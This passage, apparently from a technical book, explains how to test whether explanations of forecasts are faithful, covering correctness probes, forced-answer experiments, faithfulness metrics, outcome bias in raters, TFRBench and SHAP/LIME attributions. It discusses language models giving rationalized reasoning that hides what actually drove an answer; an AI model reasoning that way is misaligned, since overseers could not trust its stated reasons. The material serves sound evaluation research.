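An article's influence might show up in the network's internal activity even if the trace doesn't reveal it. Sarfati and colleagues looked for it there with one of their probes, the small classifiers trained to estimate from this activity whether an answer will prove correct. This probe used the activity at layer 20 of 36. It averaged the activity across the words of the text, giving more weight to the positions that training had shown to be informative. It then reduced the result to a single number and converted that into a probability with the same formula as the pneumonia model. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it gave the correct one a higher probability about 75% of the time.

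They then compared shifts in the probe's estimate with shifts in the stated probability across all 1,303 removals and 489 insertions. The rank correlation was 0.565, and the two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of cases. In the 107 removals that left the reasoning unchanged, they moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time. The probe's estimate moved by an average of 0.065 in those cases, compared with 0.088 in cases where the forecast shifted by a similar amount and the reasoning changed. The researchers describe the probe as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning.

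The probe estimates the chance that an answer is correct, and the stated probability is the model's own estimate of the same thing, so they should often move together. Suppose deleting the investigation article lowers the probe's estimate for the mayor question from 0.7 to 0.5. The network's activity now looks more like its activity on questions it got wrong. This doesn't show that the investigation was the reason or that the model concealed anything. The evaluator already knew that the forecast had moved, and still has to read the explanation to find out whether it credited the article.

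A probe trained to predict correctness may also miss important changes. If deleting an article makes the model switch to a different answer that is equally likely to be right, the probe's estimate need not change. Detecting the switch would require a probe for the content of the answer or for the evidence behind it.

Sampling noise is a problem here as well. If a run happens to sound confident, both the stated probability and the activity that the probe reads may reflect this, so they can agree even if the deleted article had no influence. Noise alone would also make the average absolute shift greater than zero. Measuring how much the probe's reading varies between runs of the same prompt would show how much of the 0.065 is noise. The correlation of 0.565 isn't directly comparable with the 0.215 for the reasoning text, because only the 0.565 includes the fabricated articles.

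### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model from the same family, needs its reasoning at all. They gave it an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it gave most often when it could reason freely.

| Question set | Forced answer matches the usual one | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
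|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

Reasoning improved accuracy on the main test set by only 1.9 percentage points. After reasoning, the model corrected a wrong forced answer 4% of the time and repeated it 72% of the time. The researchers conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins.

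The 67% is hard to interpret without knowing how often another free run would match the usual answer. If the larger model's answers vary as much as the smaller one's, a free run might match no more often, and the answers may be even more fixed than they appear from that figure. But a match doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning in the free run. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can also work it out by addition and get the same answer. To find out whether the model used a particular trace, an evaluator would have to alter the trace or measure its indirect effect, as in mediation analysis.

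Reasoning can still be true if the answer was fixed before the model wrote it. "The investigation makes a resignation likely" would be a correct explanation if the investigation had produced the immediate answer. "I leaned toward no until I considered the investigation" would be false, because the answer never changed. An evaluator could check the claim about the investigation by deleting the article and forcing an immediate answer again. If the forced forecast also drops, the article was already influencing the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

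*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) makes a similar check inside the network. It uses cases where a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and finds the concepts active in the network both times. The experimenters then subtract those concepts from the network's activity while the model answers directly. If the answer's probability falls sharply, the concepts in the reasoning also support the direct answer. If the probability hardly changes, the reasoning may be a rationalization.

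### Testing the tests

A test of faithfulness can itself be wrong, and checking it requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such explanations by editing facts stored in models, a method they call Causal Diagnosticity. For example, they edit one copy of a model so that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another so that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

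A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score. Over many pairs, the test's own score is

Diagnosticity = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A test that assigned scores at random would get 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava used two language models and four tasks, which gave eight scores per test. These are the lowest and highest for four of them:

| Test | What the evaluator does | Lowest | Highest |
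|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | Replaces the explanation with dots | 0.561 | 0.893 |
| Early Answering | Cuts the explanation short | 0.435 | 0.859 |
| Adding Mistakes | Introduces errors into the explanation | 0.402 | 0.639 |
| Simulatability | Asks an observer to predict the answer | 0.499 | 0.512 |

In the first three tests, a larger drop in the answer's probability counts as evidence of faithfulness. Filler Tokens was the most reliable test overall. It changes the text instead of the evidence. The edited-instruction test of TimeOmni-o1, the numerical forecaster that takes written reasoning as input, does the same.

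Simulatability did no better than chance in this setup, where both explanations in a pair support the same answer. An observer who predicts only that answer will nearly always do equally well with either explanation, so the result provides little evidence about tests that ask observers to predict the model's answers to new questions.

In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models' knowledge by placing the new fact in the prompt, so the faithful explanation repeats a fact already in the prompt. A test could score well just by reacting to this repetition. The researchers also tried changing the network's parameters instead, on three tasks. Scores were similar on two of them, but on the third, fact-checking, this method often failed to change the model's knowledge.

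The scores also depend on how they are calculated. An earlier version of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* counted ties as failures, so simulatability scored near zero and the word-insertion test scored exactly zero on every task. That version described paraphrasing the explanation as the most reliable test. For one combination of model and task, Filler Tokens scored 0.280 in the earlier version and 0.893 in the final one.

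The final version leaves out the word-insertion test because Causal Diagnosticity can't evaluate it. The method supplies a fixed pair of explanations, but the word-insertion test changes the input and requires the model to write a new explanation. For the same reason, the method can't evaluate a comparison of a forecaster's traces before and after an article is removed, so the most reliable of these scores are for tests that measure something different from that comparison.

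Other comparisons also show limited agreement. Shen and colleagues compared several automatic tests with their experts' labels on logic questions. Cohen's kappa never exceeded 0.30, and for some tests it was below zero, meaning less agreement than expected by chance. Zaman and Srivastava applied two other tests to traces that the hint test had labeled unfaithful. For some models, more than half of these traces passed one of the other tests.

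The tests disagree partly because they examine different claims. The hint test checks whether the text names a particular influence, while Filler Tokens checks whether the text affects the answer. A trace can therefore fail one and pass the other without either test being wrong. A better score on one test doesn't establish faithfulness in general, and Sun notes that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve its results on others.

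When an explanation names the evidence behind a forecast, the most relevant of these tests is deleting that evidence. This holds only if the evaluator repeats the runs often enough and checks for other sources of the same information. Replacing the explanation with dots can't show whether the poll or the investigation moved the forecast for the mayor.

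## Keeping forecast accuracy out of the faithfulness score

An evaluator can switch off the toy forecaster's holiday flag to test an explanation without knowing the outcome. In many evaluations, a person or a language model rates the explanation instead. Forecast accuracy can affect that rating if the rater knows the outcome, the text mentions the forecaster's past errors, or the scoring rules directly reward good forecasts.

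### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides that a man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had taken the same risk for the same reasons.

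The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had still rated decisions higher when the decisions turned out well. The eighth was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, and all four showed the bias.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description mentioned. So Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. In one gamble, a man gives up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

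*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The students in the original study had seen both, and many said they repeated the rating they remembered, which probably made the effect look smaller. In the replication, ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64.

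These experiments tested ratings of decisions, so they don't show how much an outcome would change a rating of faithfulness. But they suggest that telling raters to ignore the outcome wouldn't be enough to keep it from affecting their ratings.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Someone evaluating a black box also lacks information, but the forecast is much better evidence of how the forecaster works than the size of its miss. A forecast of 110 after a week at 100 shows that something raised it by 10, whether the town then uses 88 or 110. The outcome mostly adds information about the town. At best it suggests what the forecaster could have learned from similar weeks in the past, and here it would be misleading, because an evaluator who saw demand fall in the holiday week might conclude that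 the forecaster had learned to lower its forecasts for holidays.

### Three kinds of evidence to avoid

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against measuring faithfulness with people's ratings of explanations, "gold labels" or users' performance. They object to ratings because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it wouldn't need the explanation. People can only judge whether an explanation sounds right, so their ratings measure plausibility.

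Gold labels are answers or explanations that people supply as correct, so they reflect what people think the model should do. A grid expert's gold explanation for the holiday week might be that offices will close and demand will fall. The explanation "the forecaster added 10 for the holiday" would score badly against it, even though that is what the forecaster did.

User performance, which is how well people do a task with the help of the explanations, is a poor test of faithfulness. The imaginary system whose random highlights look sensible only when the model is right shows why. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time. A user who can't tell good answers from bad might accept them all and be correct 70% of the time. With the highlights, the user could accept only the answers with sensible-looking highlights, reject the rest, and be correct every time. Performance would rise by 30 percentage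 points, although the highlights are random. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between the plausibility of explanations and the model's performance, however small, will help users in this way.

People can still take part in an evaluation through, for example, a simulatability test, where they only predict the forecaster's output and don't have to decide whether an explanation is good. People who know the forecaster's rule, for example because they wrote it, can also judge faithfulness directly.

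### TFRBench and reasoning that must forecast well

Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *TFRBench*, introduce a benchmark for the reasoning that accompanies numerical forecasts. It covers energy, retail sales, web and cloud traffic, transportation and stock prices. The researchers wanted reference texts to compare each model's reasoning with, but no dataset comes with correct reasoning. They had a team of language-model agents write it:

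1. One agent searches the web for relevant events, both in the historical period and in the period to forecast.
2. Another writes reasoning about the trend, the seasonal pattern and the events, and revises it after a fact-check.
3. A third turns the reasoning and the history into a forecast without seeing the actual future values.
4. A verifier scores the reasoning from 1 to 5, given the size of the forecast's error.
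5. If the forecast doesn't beat a simple baseline, the writer gets feedback and tries again, for up to three rounds.

The measure of error is the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = average error of the forecast / average error of the baseline on past data

A forecast with a MASE below 1 beats a baseline that repeats the value from one season earlier. The researchers kept a text only if its MASE was below 1 and its verifier score was at least 4, which removed 83.9% of the 103,660 candidates.

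Suppose someone used the same filter on explanations of the toy forecaster, and that repeating last week's demand had missed by 8 on average in the past. The holiday forecast missed by 22, so its MASE is 22/8, or 2.75. The December forecast missed by 1, so its MASE is about 0.13. The verifier's instructions associate a MASE above 2 with the lowest score and one below 0.5 with the highest. The filter would therefore reject the correct explanation of the holiday forecast, while the false explanation of the December forecast, which cites cold weather, would easily meet the accuracy requirement.

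The filter makes more sense in TFRBench, where the aim is to find reasoning that leads to good forecasts. But it also affects how the researchers check their own work. They cite a strong correlation between the verifier's scores and the MASE as a sign that the verifier is well calibrated. The verifier receives the MASE and instructions on which score goes with it, so much of this correlation would appear even if the reasoning had no effect on the scores. A stress test provides better evidence that the text also affects the scores. When the researchers added fabricated events or the wrong subject matter to 50 reference texts, the average score fell from 4.22 to 1.34.

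To evaluate a new model, a judge (Gemini 3 Pro) receives the model's reasoning and forecast, the reference reasoning, and the actual future values. It scores the model's domain knowledge, its identification of trend and seasonality, the relevance of the events it mentions, and whether its reasoning supports its numbers. The last score, logic-to-number consistency, is the closest to faithfulness because it compares the text with the forecast, but an unfaithful explanation can also be consistent with the forecast. The judge also sees the actual values while scoring.

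Consistency and correctness can differ widely. On New York taxi trips, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning scored 4.87 for consistency with its own numbers but only 2.68 for identifying the trend and seasonality. Three human experts rated 20 samples without seeing the MASE or the verifier's scores. For forecasting correctness, they gave texts that had passed the filter 3.88 and rejected texts 2.72. The difference in consistency was much smaller, with scores of 4.07 and 3.78. Consistency may therefore depend less on accuracy than the other scores do, though 20 samples is very few.

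Ahamed and colleagues also found that models with better reasoning scores made more accurate forecasts. The scoring method produces part of this relationship, because the judge sees the actual values and rewards reasoning that identifies the trend correctly. The benchmark measures how informed and correct a model's reasoning about a series is, which helps someone choose a forecaster, but it doesn't show whether the model used that reasoning to make its forecast.

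### Ratings that rise with the quality of the forecaster

The language models that judged explanations of household electricity forecasts for Lukassen and colleagues in *From XAI to Stories* gave each one several ratings. One, which the researchers call accuracy, concerns the text and not the forecast. It measures whether the explanation correctly reports the information that the explainer received. Another measures usefulness to lay readers. These are the averages for the three machine-learning forecasters, along with R², the share of the variation in weekly use that each forecaster accounts for:

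| Forecaster | R² | Agreement with supplied information | Usefulness to lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.69 | 4.56 | 4.53 |
| Random forest | 0.37 | 4.53 | 4.29 |
| Small neural network | 0.21 | 4.50 | 4.12 |

Chance could easily explain the small differences in agreement, but not the differences in usefulness. The similar agreement scores don't show that the explanations were equally faithful for good and bad forecasters. Explanations written without any feature attributions scored 4.49 for agreement, almost as high as those written with SHAP (4.53) or LIME (4.57), even though the explainer had no direct evidence of what had moved the forecast.

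The judges were instructed to check only the information that the explainer had received, and not to penalize an explanation for leaving out anything else. Under these instructions, the explanation "last week's demand was 100 and the forecast is 110" could get full marks for the toy forecaster.

The agreement score detects some errors. Explanations from Llama-3, the smallest language model in the study, averaged 4.18, compared with 4.73 for GPT-4o. But the score can't detect a missing cause that the explainer never knew about, or an attribution that was wrong to begin with. The flat scores therefore show only that explainers reported their information about equally well whichever forecaster it came from, not that their explanations were equally faithful.

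Ratings of usefulness to lay readers probably varied partly because every explainer received the forecaster's error figures and R², and the prompt asked it to explain how much confidence the forecast deserved. The judges considered whether the explanation helped a lay reader understand and trust the prediction. An honest explanation of the neural network's forecast would mention the network's large errors, which might lower the rating even if the judge never saw the outcome.

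The neural network's forecasts may also have looked wrong. In all three test weeks that the explanations covered, its forecast was well outside the range of the previous seven weeks. In November 2009, for example, it predicted 262 kilowatt-hours after seven weeks between 162 and 216. XGBoost's forecasts were inside the range or less than 2 kilowatt-hours below it. A reader might find any explanation of such an extreme forecast unconvincing.

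This could also help explain a result that a simple link with accuracy doesn't. SARIMAX, the readable statistical model, had the second-highest R², at 0.55, but among explanations written without attributions, those of its forecasts were rated lowest for usefulness to lay readers, at 4.04. Its forecasts fell outside the recent range in two of the three weeks. Lukassen and colleagues suggest instead that its coefficients may be harder for language models to put into plain words. Four forecasters and three weeks are too few to decide between these two possibilities. The researchers also chose weeks in which the forecasters' errors came in the same order, so the study didn't test what happens when the weakest forecaster does best.

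The average of all four ratings was 4.38 for XGBoost, 4.23 for the random forest and 4.19 for the neural network, which puts the models in the same order as R² does. Anyone who took that average as a measure of faithfulness would wrongly conclude that the more accurate models had more faithful explanations.

### Reasoning as a clue to accuracy

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), Karvetski, Huang and colleagues ask instead whether well-reasoned explanations tend to accompany accurate forecasts. They studied 55,463 forecasts, each with a written rationale, that people made in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. They used GPT-4o to score every rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as the use of statistics or signs of confirmation bias. They then used a statistical procedure to weight the patterns so that they predicted accuracy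 as well as possible.

The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season. It was better at identifying poor forecasts than the best ones.

Accuracy belongs in this score because the score is meant to predict accuracy, like the probe that Sarfati and colleagues trained to estimate whether a model's answers were correct. But the score doesn't measure whether a rationale gives the real reason for a forecast. Someone could choose 70% on a hunch, then write a careful comparison with similar past events and score well.

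Other participants in the tournament had rated some of the rationales for usefulness without seeing the probabilities. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the combined score on the same rationales. The average rating correlated much more strongly with length (0.62 with the square root of the word count), which had almost no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts. Hiding the forecast from human raters therefore doesn't make their ratings a measure of how the forecaster reasoned.

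### A procedure for separating the scores

Five precautions would keep most of these influences out of a faithfulness score:

1. Save the explanation, the input and a copy of the forecaster before anyone knows the outcome.
2. Hide the outcome and any performance figures from whoever scores the explanation.
3. Change the outcome in a test run and check that the score stays the same.
4. Report the scores for accurate and inaccurate forecasts separately.
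5. Include forecasters with known rules that are deliberately wrong.

For the toy forecaster, the evaluator saves the program, its inputs, the forecast of 110 and two competing explanations before the holiday week. One explanation is "it added 10 for the holiday" and the other is "it added 10 for the cold spell, and it is usually within 5." The evaluator removes "it is usually within 5" from the copy used for scoring, because it describes the forecaster's record. The evaluator then switches off the holiday and the cold spell in turn to see which explanation is right, before the town has used any electricity that week.

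Saving explanations early is especially important when the judge is a language model. Its training data may have included the outcomes of old events, in which case hiding them from the judge wouldn't help. Some public data, such as the Apple and Amazon stock prices in TFRBench, carry this risk. Karvetski and colleagues addressed a similar problem by repeating their analysis on forecasts made after GPT-4o's training data ended. The correlations were only slightly lower, at 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters.

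For the third precaution, the evaluator replaces the actual demand of 88 with, say, 109. A score that comes from rerunning the forecaster can't change, unless the software is using the outcome somewhere by mistake. A rater's score can. One way to measure this is to give the same explanation to two groups of raters, telling one group that demand was 88 and the other that it was 109:

Outcome effect = average score with the accurate outcome − average score with the inaccurate outcome

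If the averages are 4.1 and 3.3, the outcome effect is 0.8, so the rating partly measures accuracy. Each person should rate only one version, because people may remember and repeat their first answer. The final scores should come from raters who saw no outcome.

The same method works for performance figures. Lukassen and colleagues could have shown judges the same explanation in two versions, one with a stated R² of 0.69 and the other with 0.21. A difference in the ratings would have shown that the figure itself affected the judges.

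Separate reporting can reveal problems that an average hides. Suppose a rater who knows the outcomes scores explanations of the toy forecaster from 1 to 5, for both the holiday week and the December week in which the forecast was nearly perfect:

| Explanation | Forecast 110, outcome 88 | Forecast 130, outcome 129 |
|---|---|---|
| "It added 10 for the holiday" | 2 | 3 |
| "It added 10 for the cold spell" | 2 | 5 |

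The rater can't tell the explanations apart in the week with the bad forecast and strongly prefers the false one in the week with the good forecast. A faithfulness score should favor the true explanation, the holiday one, by the same amount in both weeks.

The toy forecaster also shows why deliberately wrong rules are useful. Suppose a corrected version subtracts 12 for a holiday, so it forecasts 88 for the holiday week. An explainer is given both versions' forecasts and told that a holiday and a cold spell are coming, but it isn't given either rule. Using common sense, it attributes the corrected version's 88 to closed offices and the original's 110 to electric heaters. It is right that the holiday changed the corrected version's forecast, but wrong about the original. If the evaluator tested only the corrected version, the explainer's guess would look like knowledge of how the forecaster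 works.

A one-line rule is much simpler than a real black box, so for a harder test the evaluator could create artificial records in which holidays always raise demand by 10, train a neural network on them, and have it forecast for the real town. The evaluator would have to switch the holiday on and off to confirm that the network had learned the rule. A score that ranks a sensible but false explanation above the known rule isn't measuring faithfulness, though a score that passes these tests could still fail on more complicated forecasters.

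### Why a correlation may remain

A sound faithfulness score may still be correlated with accuracy. For example, an explainer that relies on common sense will often guess correctly which causes an accurate forecaster uses, because accurate forecasters often use causes that make sense to people. Its explanations of accurate forecasts would then really be more faithful, and the evaluator should report that difference rather than adjust the scores to remove it.

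Question difficulty can also create a correlation, even when accuracy and faithfulness have no connection among questions of equal difficulty. Suppose a language model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On easy questions, 80% of the forecasts are accurate and 80% of the explanations are faithful. On hard questions, both figures are 40%. If accuracy and faithfulness are independent within each group, the results are:

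| Share of explanations that are faithful | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| Inaccurate forecasts | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

The difference of 17 percentage points in the last column arises only because most of the accurate forecasts are on easy questions. An evaluator can check for this by comparing questions of similar difficulty. Karvetski and colleagues control for difficulty by measuring each forecast against the median of other recent forecasts on the same question:

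Relative accuracy = Brier score of the crowd − Brier score of the forecaster

If an event happens after the crowd gave it 60% and the forecaster 70%, the result is 0.16 − 0.09, or 0.07. A positive number means the forecaster did better than the crowd.

Accuracy can still influence a faithfulness score when the correlation between them is near zero. An event with a true probability of 10% still happens one time in ten, and when it does, a forecast of 10% looks bad. Karvetski and colleagues say this noise is why their correlation was so much lower for single forecasts than for forecasters' averages over many questions. A rating that rewards a forecaster's general reliability could therefore show little correlation with the accuracy of individual forecasts. A more direct test is to change only the outcome or the stated error figures and compare the ratings.

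## Errors inherited from feature attributions

Many written explanations of numerical forecasts, including many that Lukassen and colleagues studied, put feature attributions into words. If the attributions credit the wrong input, the text will be unfaithful even if it reports them perfectly.

### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are its forecast. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the forecast when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

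Someone first has to decide what the forecaster should receive in place of an input that hasn't been added yet. One option is to use the values from a baseline week. For the toy forecaster, take a baseline with a starting demand of 95 and no holiday:

| Inputs with their real values | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 95 |
| Last week's demand (100) | 100 |
| Holiday | 105 |
| Both | 110 |

Last week's demand adds 5 to the forecast whether it is included first or second, and the holiday adds 10. The credits total 15, the difference between the forecast of 110 and the baseline forecast of 95.

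For n inputs, the credit for input i is

SHAP(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the forecast when only those inputs have their real values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, it is always one half.

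Hertel and colleagues list four properties that only this rule has in combination. The credits add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal credit, an input that never changes anything gets none, and an input's credit for the sum of two models is the sum of its credits for each model.

Averaging over the order in which inputs are added matters when the inputs interact. The forecaster described earlier adds 10 only if a holiday falls on a weekday. Neither fact raises the forecast alone, so whichever is added second gets the full 10, and each averages 5. These credits total 10, whereas removing each fact in turn gives a total of 20. But an explanation saying "the holiday added 5" would still mislead a grid operator, because the forecast would fall by 10 without the holiday.

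### How LIME fits a simpler model

LIME creates random variations of an input, runs the forecaster on them and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026), in *Validating Explainer Methods*, describe the procedure as a search for the simple model g that minimizes

mismatch between g and the forecaster near the input + penalty for the complexity of g

The coefficients of g are the attributions. For the toy forecaster, LIME should give coefficients of about 1 for last week's demand and 10 for the holiday. The 1 is the rate at which the forecast rises for each extra unit of demand, whereas SHAP's 5 is an amount relative to a baseline. An explainer that treated the rate as an amount might write that the holiday mattered ten times as much as demand.

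A straight line also fits poorly where the forecaster changes its behavior. One version of the toy forecaster discards any reading above 105 and uses the average of the four weeks before it. Suppose that average and last week's reading are both 105, and LIME tries readings spread evenly on both sides of 105. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5, but the forecaster's slope is 1 below 105 and 0 above it. LIME also generates its variations randomly, so it can give different attributions for the same forecast on different runs.

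### Two lags that move together

Most time-series forecasting models take several recent values, called lags, as inputs. Neighboring lags tend to be similar, so a forecast can be attributed to them in more than one defensible way.

Suppose the toy forecaster's input file also includes demand from two weeks ago, which the rule does not use. Both lags are 100 this time. They have the same average, 95, and the same variance, and their correlation is 0.8. Leaving the holiday aside, the forecast is 5 above average, and SHAP divides that 5 between the lags.

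The interventional version of SHAP fills in a missing lag independently of the other, so last week's demand gets all 5 and demand two weeks ago gets nothing. The observational version estimates the missing lag from the known one. If demand two weeks ago was 5 above average, last week's demand was probably about 0.8 × 5 = 4 above. Demand two weeks ago therefore adds 4 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, an average of 2. Last week's demand adds 5 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, an average of 3.

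| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's demand | 5 | 3 |
| Demand two weeks ago | 0 | 2 |

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both the interventional and observational versions of Shapley values are legitimate. The interventional version is true to the model because it credits only inputs that the model uses, while the observational version is true to the data because it spreads credit among inputs that carry the same information.

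Observational and interventional attributions differed for a linear model that predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational attributions also gave credit to body mass index, which the model had never received. In a second experiment, hypothetical loan applicants changed their highest-ranked characteristics to the average. Their predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. But in a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational ranking was better at finding those genes.

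Faithfulness requires the interventional version, because changing the demand value from two weeks ago would not change the toy forecaster's output. Chen and colleagues also recommend this version whenever the goal is to explain the model itself. They consider the observational version useful for detecting bias, because it can reveal that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive characteristic its developers left out. An explanation based on the observational version should describe the older lag as informative about the forecast, not as something the forecaster used.

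### Weeks that could never happen

The interventional version combines values from different times, so it can create inputs unlike any the forecaster was trained on. Hertel and colleagues give as examples a series in which Friday noon follows Monday midnight and a temperature of 30 °C in winter. The model's forecasts for such inputs can be arbitrary, but they still affect the attributions.

Suppose the toy forecaster has a different safeguard. If the last two weeks differ by more than 20, it assumes a faulty meter and uses the older figure. Demand in the town never really jumps that much, so in practice the forecaster always uses last week's demand. SHAP now explains a forecast of 100 in a week without a holiday, against a winter baseline in which both lags were 130:

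| Last week's demand | Demand two weeks ago | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (baseline) | 130 (baseline) | 130 |
| 100 | 130 (baseline) | 130 |
| 130 (baseline) | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Changing last week's demand never changes the forecast in this table, so SHAP attributes the whole difference of −30 to demand two weeks ago. Both rows that mix real and baseline values trigger the safeguard. An explainer would report that demand two weeks ago lowered the forecast, although the forecast of 100 came from last week's demand.

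SHAP also takes a lot of computation on long series. Each electricity load forecast in Hertel and colleagues' study used 2,184 input values. Permutation SHAP, a common shortcut, samples some of the possible orders of the inputs rather than trying them all. With ten orders, each run forward and backward, and 100 random fillings for the missing values, one explanation would need 4,368,000 runs of the model. They used only two orders for most of their analysis, which makes the estimates less precise.

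Permutation SHAP is nevertheless a standard choice. *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2026), which describes the forecasting library Darts, lists it as the default for explaining neural forecasters.

### Forecasters that can do without some inputs

Attribution methods don't need to invent values for missing inputs if the forecaster can work without them. Hertel and colleagues built a Transformer called SHAPformer that learns to do this during training. It also treats each past day as a single input, so computing attributions takes far fewer runs.

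Hertel and colleagues tested SHAPformer on artificial data for which they had calculated the correct attributions. SHAPformer's attributions were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 to 11.1 for three other SHAP methods applied to an ordinary Transformer. However, the correct attributions came from the process that generated the data, not from either trained model, so the test shows mainly that SHAPformer's attributions are true to the data. Hertel and colleagues argue that they are also true to the model, but acknowledge that different attributions could be valid for a model that had learned different dependencies.

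Some time-series foundation models can forecast when some of their input is missing. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, used this to explain Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, which forecast the next day's load for a German grid operator. They divided the past load into four periods and added temperature, sunlight, and a flag for Sundays and public holidays. This gave seven groups with 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so they could try them all. An explanation took about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 6 minutes for TabPFN-TS.

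Past load received 89% of the total credit for Chronos-2 and 87% for TabPFN-TS. The two models were about equally accurate but used the holiday flag differently. TabPFN-TS relied on it to predict lower demand on Sundays, while Chronos-2 mostly inferred the weekly pattern from past load. "The Sunday forecast is lower because the holiday flag is on" would therefore be a good explanation for TabPFN-TS but a poor one for Chronos-2.

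The attributions also helped explain why Chronos-2 predicted too little demand on January 7, the first working day after the Christmas period. The holiday flag correctly raised the forecast, but the low load on the previous day, a public holiday, lowered it. This could show a grid operator why the model struggles after holidays.

Hertel and colleagues checked these explanations against what experts know about electricity demand, such as the effect of cold weather on heating, which tests their plausibility but not their faithfulness to the model.

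Leaving out an input can also change how a model uses the others. Without the holiday flag, a model may rely on past load for the same information. The credit for the flag then depends partly on how well the model forecasts without it, which isn't quite the same as how the model used the flag when it was available.

### The choice of baseline

Even a correct calculation gives different credits for different baselines. Here are three for the toy forecaster's 110:

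| Baseline | Last week's demand | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week, starting demand 95 | +5 | +10 |
| Earlier holiday week, starting demand 120 | −20 | 0 |
| Average of past weeks, starting demand 95, holiday in one week in ten | +5 | +9 |

All three rows are correct, but an explainer given the second row without its baseline might write that the holiday had no effect, even though switching it off would lower the forecast by 10. With the third baseline, every ordinary week gets a credit of −1 for not having a holiday, which would sound odd in a written explanation.

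Some inputs have no sensible baseline. Hertel and colleagues point out in the SHAPformer study that every sequence of weekdays is equally common, so none of them is neutral, and that seven Mondays in a row is impossible. A written explanation can at least include the comparison it relies on, as in "the holiday raised the forecast by 10 compared with an ordinary week."

### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who did this kind of work, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Most of them cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

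The researchers turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common:

Feature agreement = inputs in both top-k lists / k

One study compared six feature attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to under 10% of the top words. Disagreement was generally worse for models with more inputs, which suggests it could be a serious problem for forecasting models that receive hundreds of time steps. In a separate online study, 86% of responses came from people who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

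SHAP and LIME can rank features differently and both be correct, because SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to the forecast relative to a baseline, while LIME measures how much the forecast changes per unit of each feature. If the toy forecaster's baseline has a starting demand of 80, SHAP attributes 20 to last week's demand and 10 to the holiday, so demand ranks first. LIME's coefficients are still 1 for demand and 10 for the holiday, so the holiday ranks first.

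Two attribution methods can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them more often. That would make attributions easier to use, but users would still need to check them against the model.

### Attributions that miss the model

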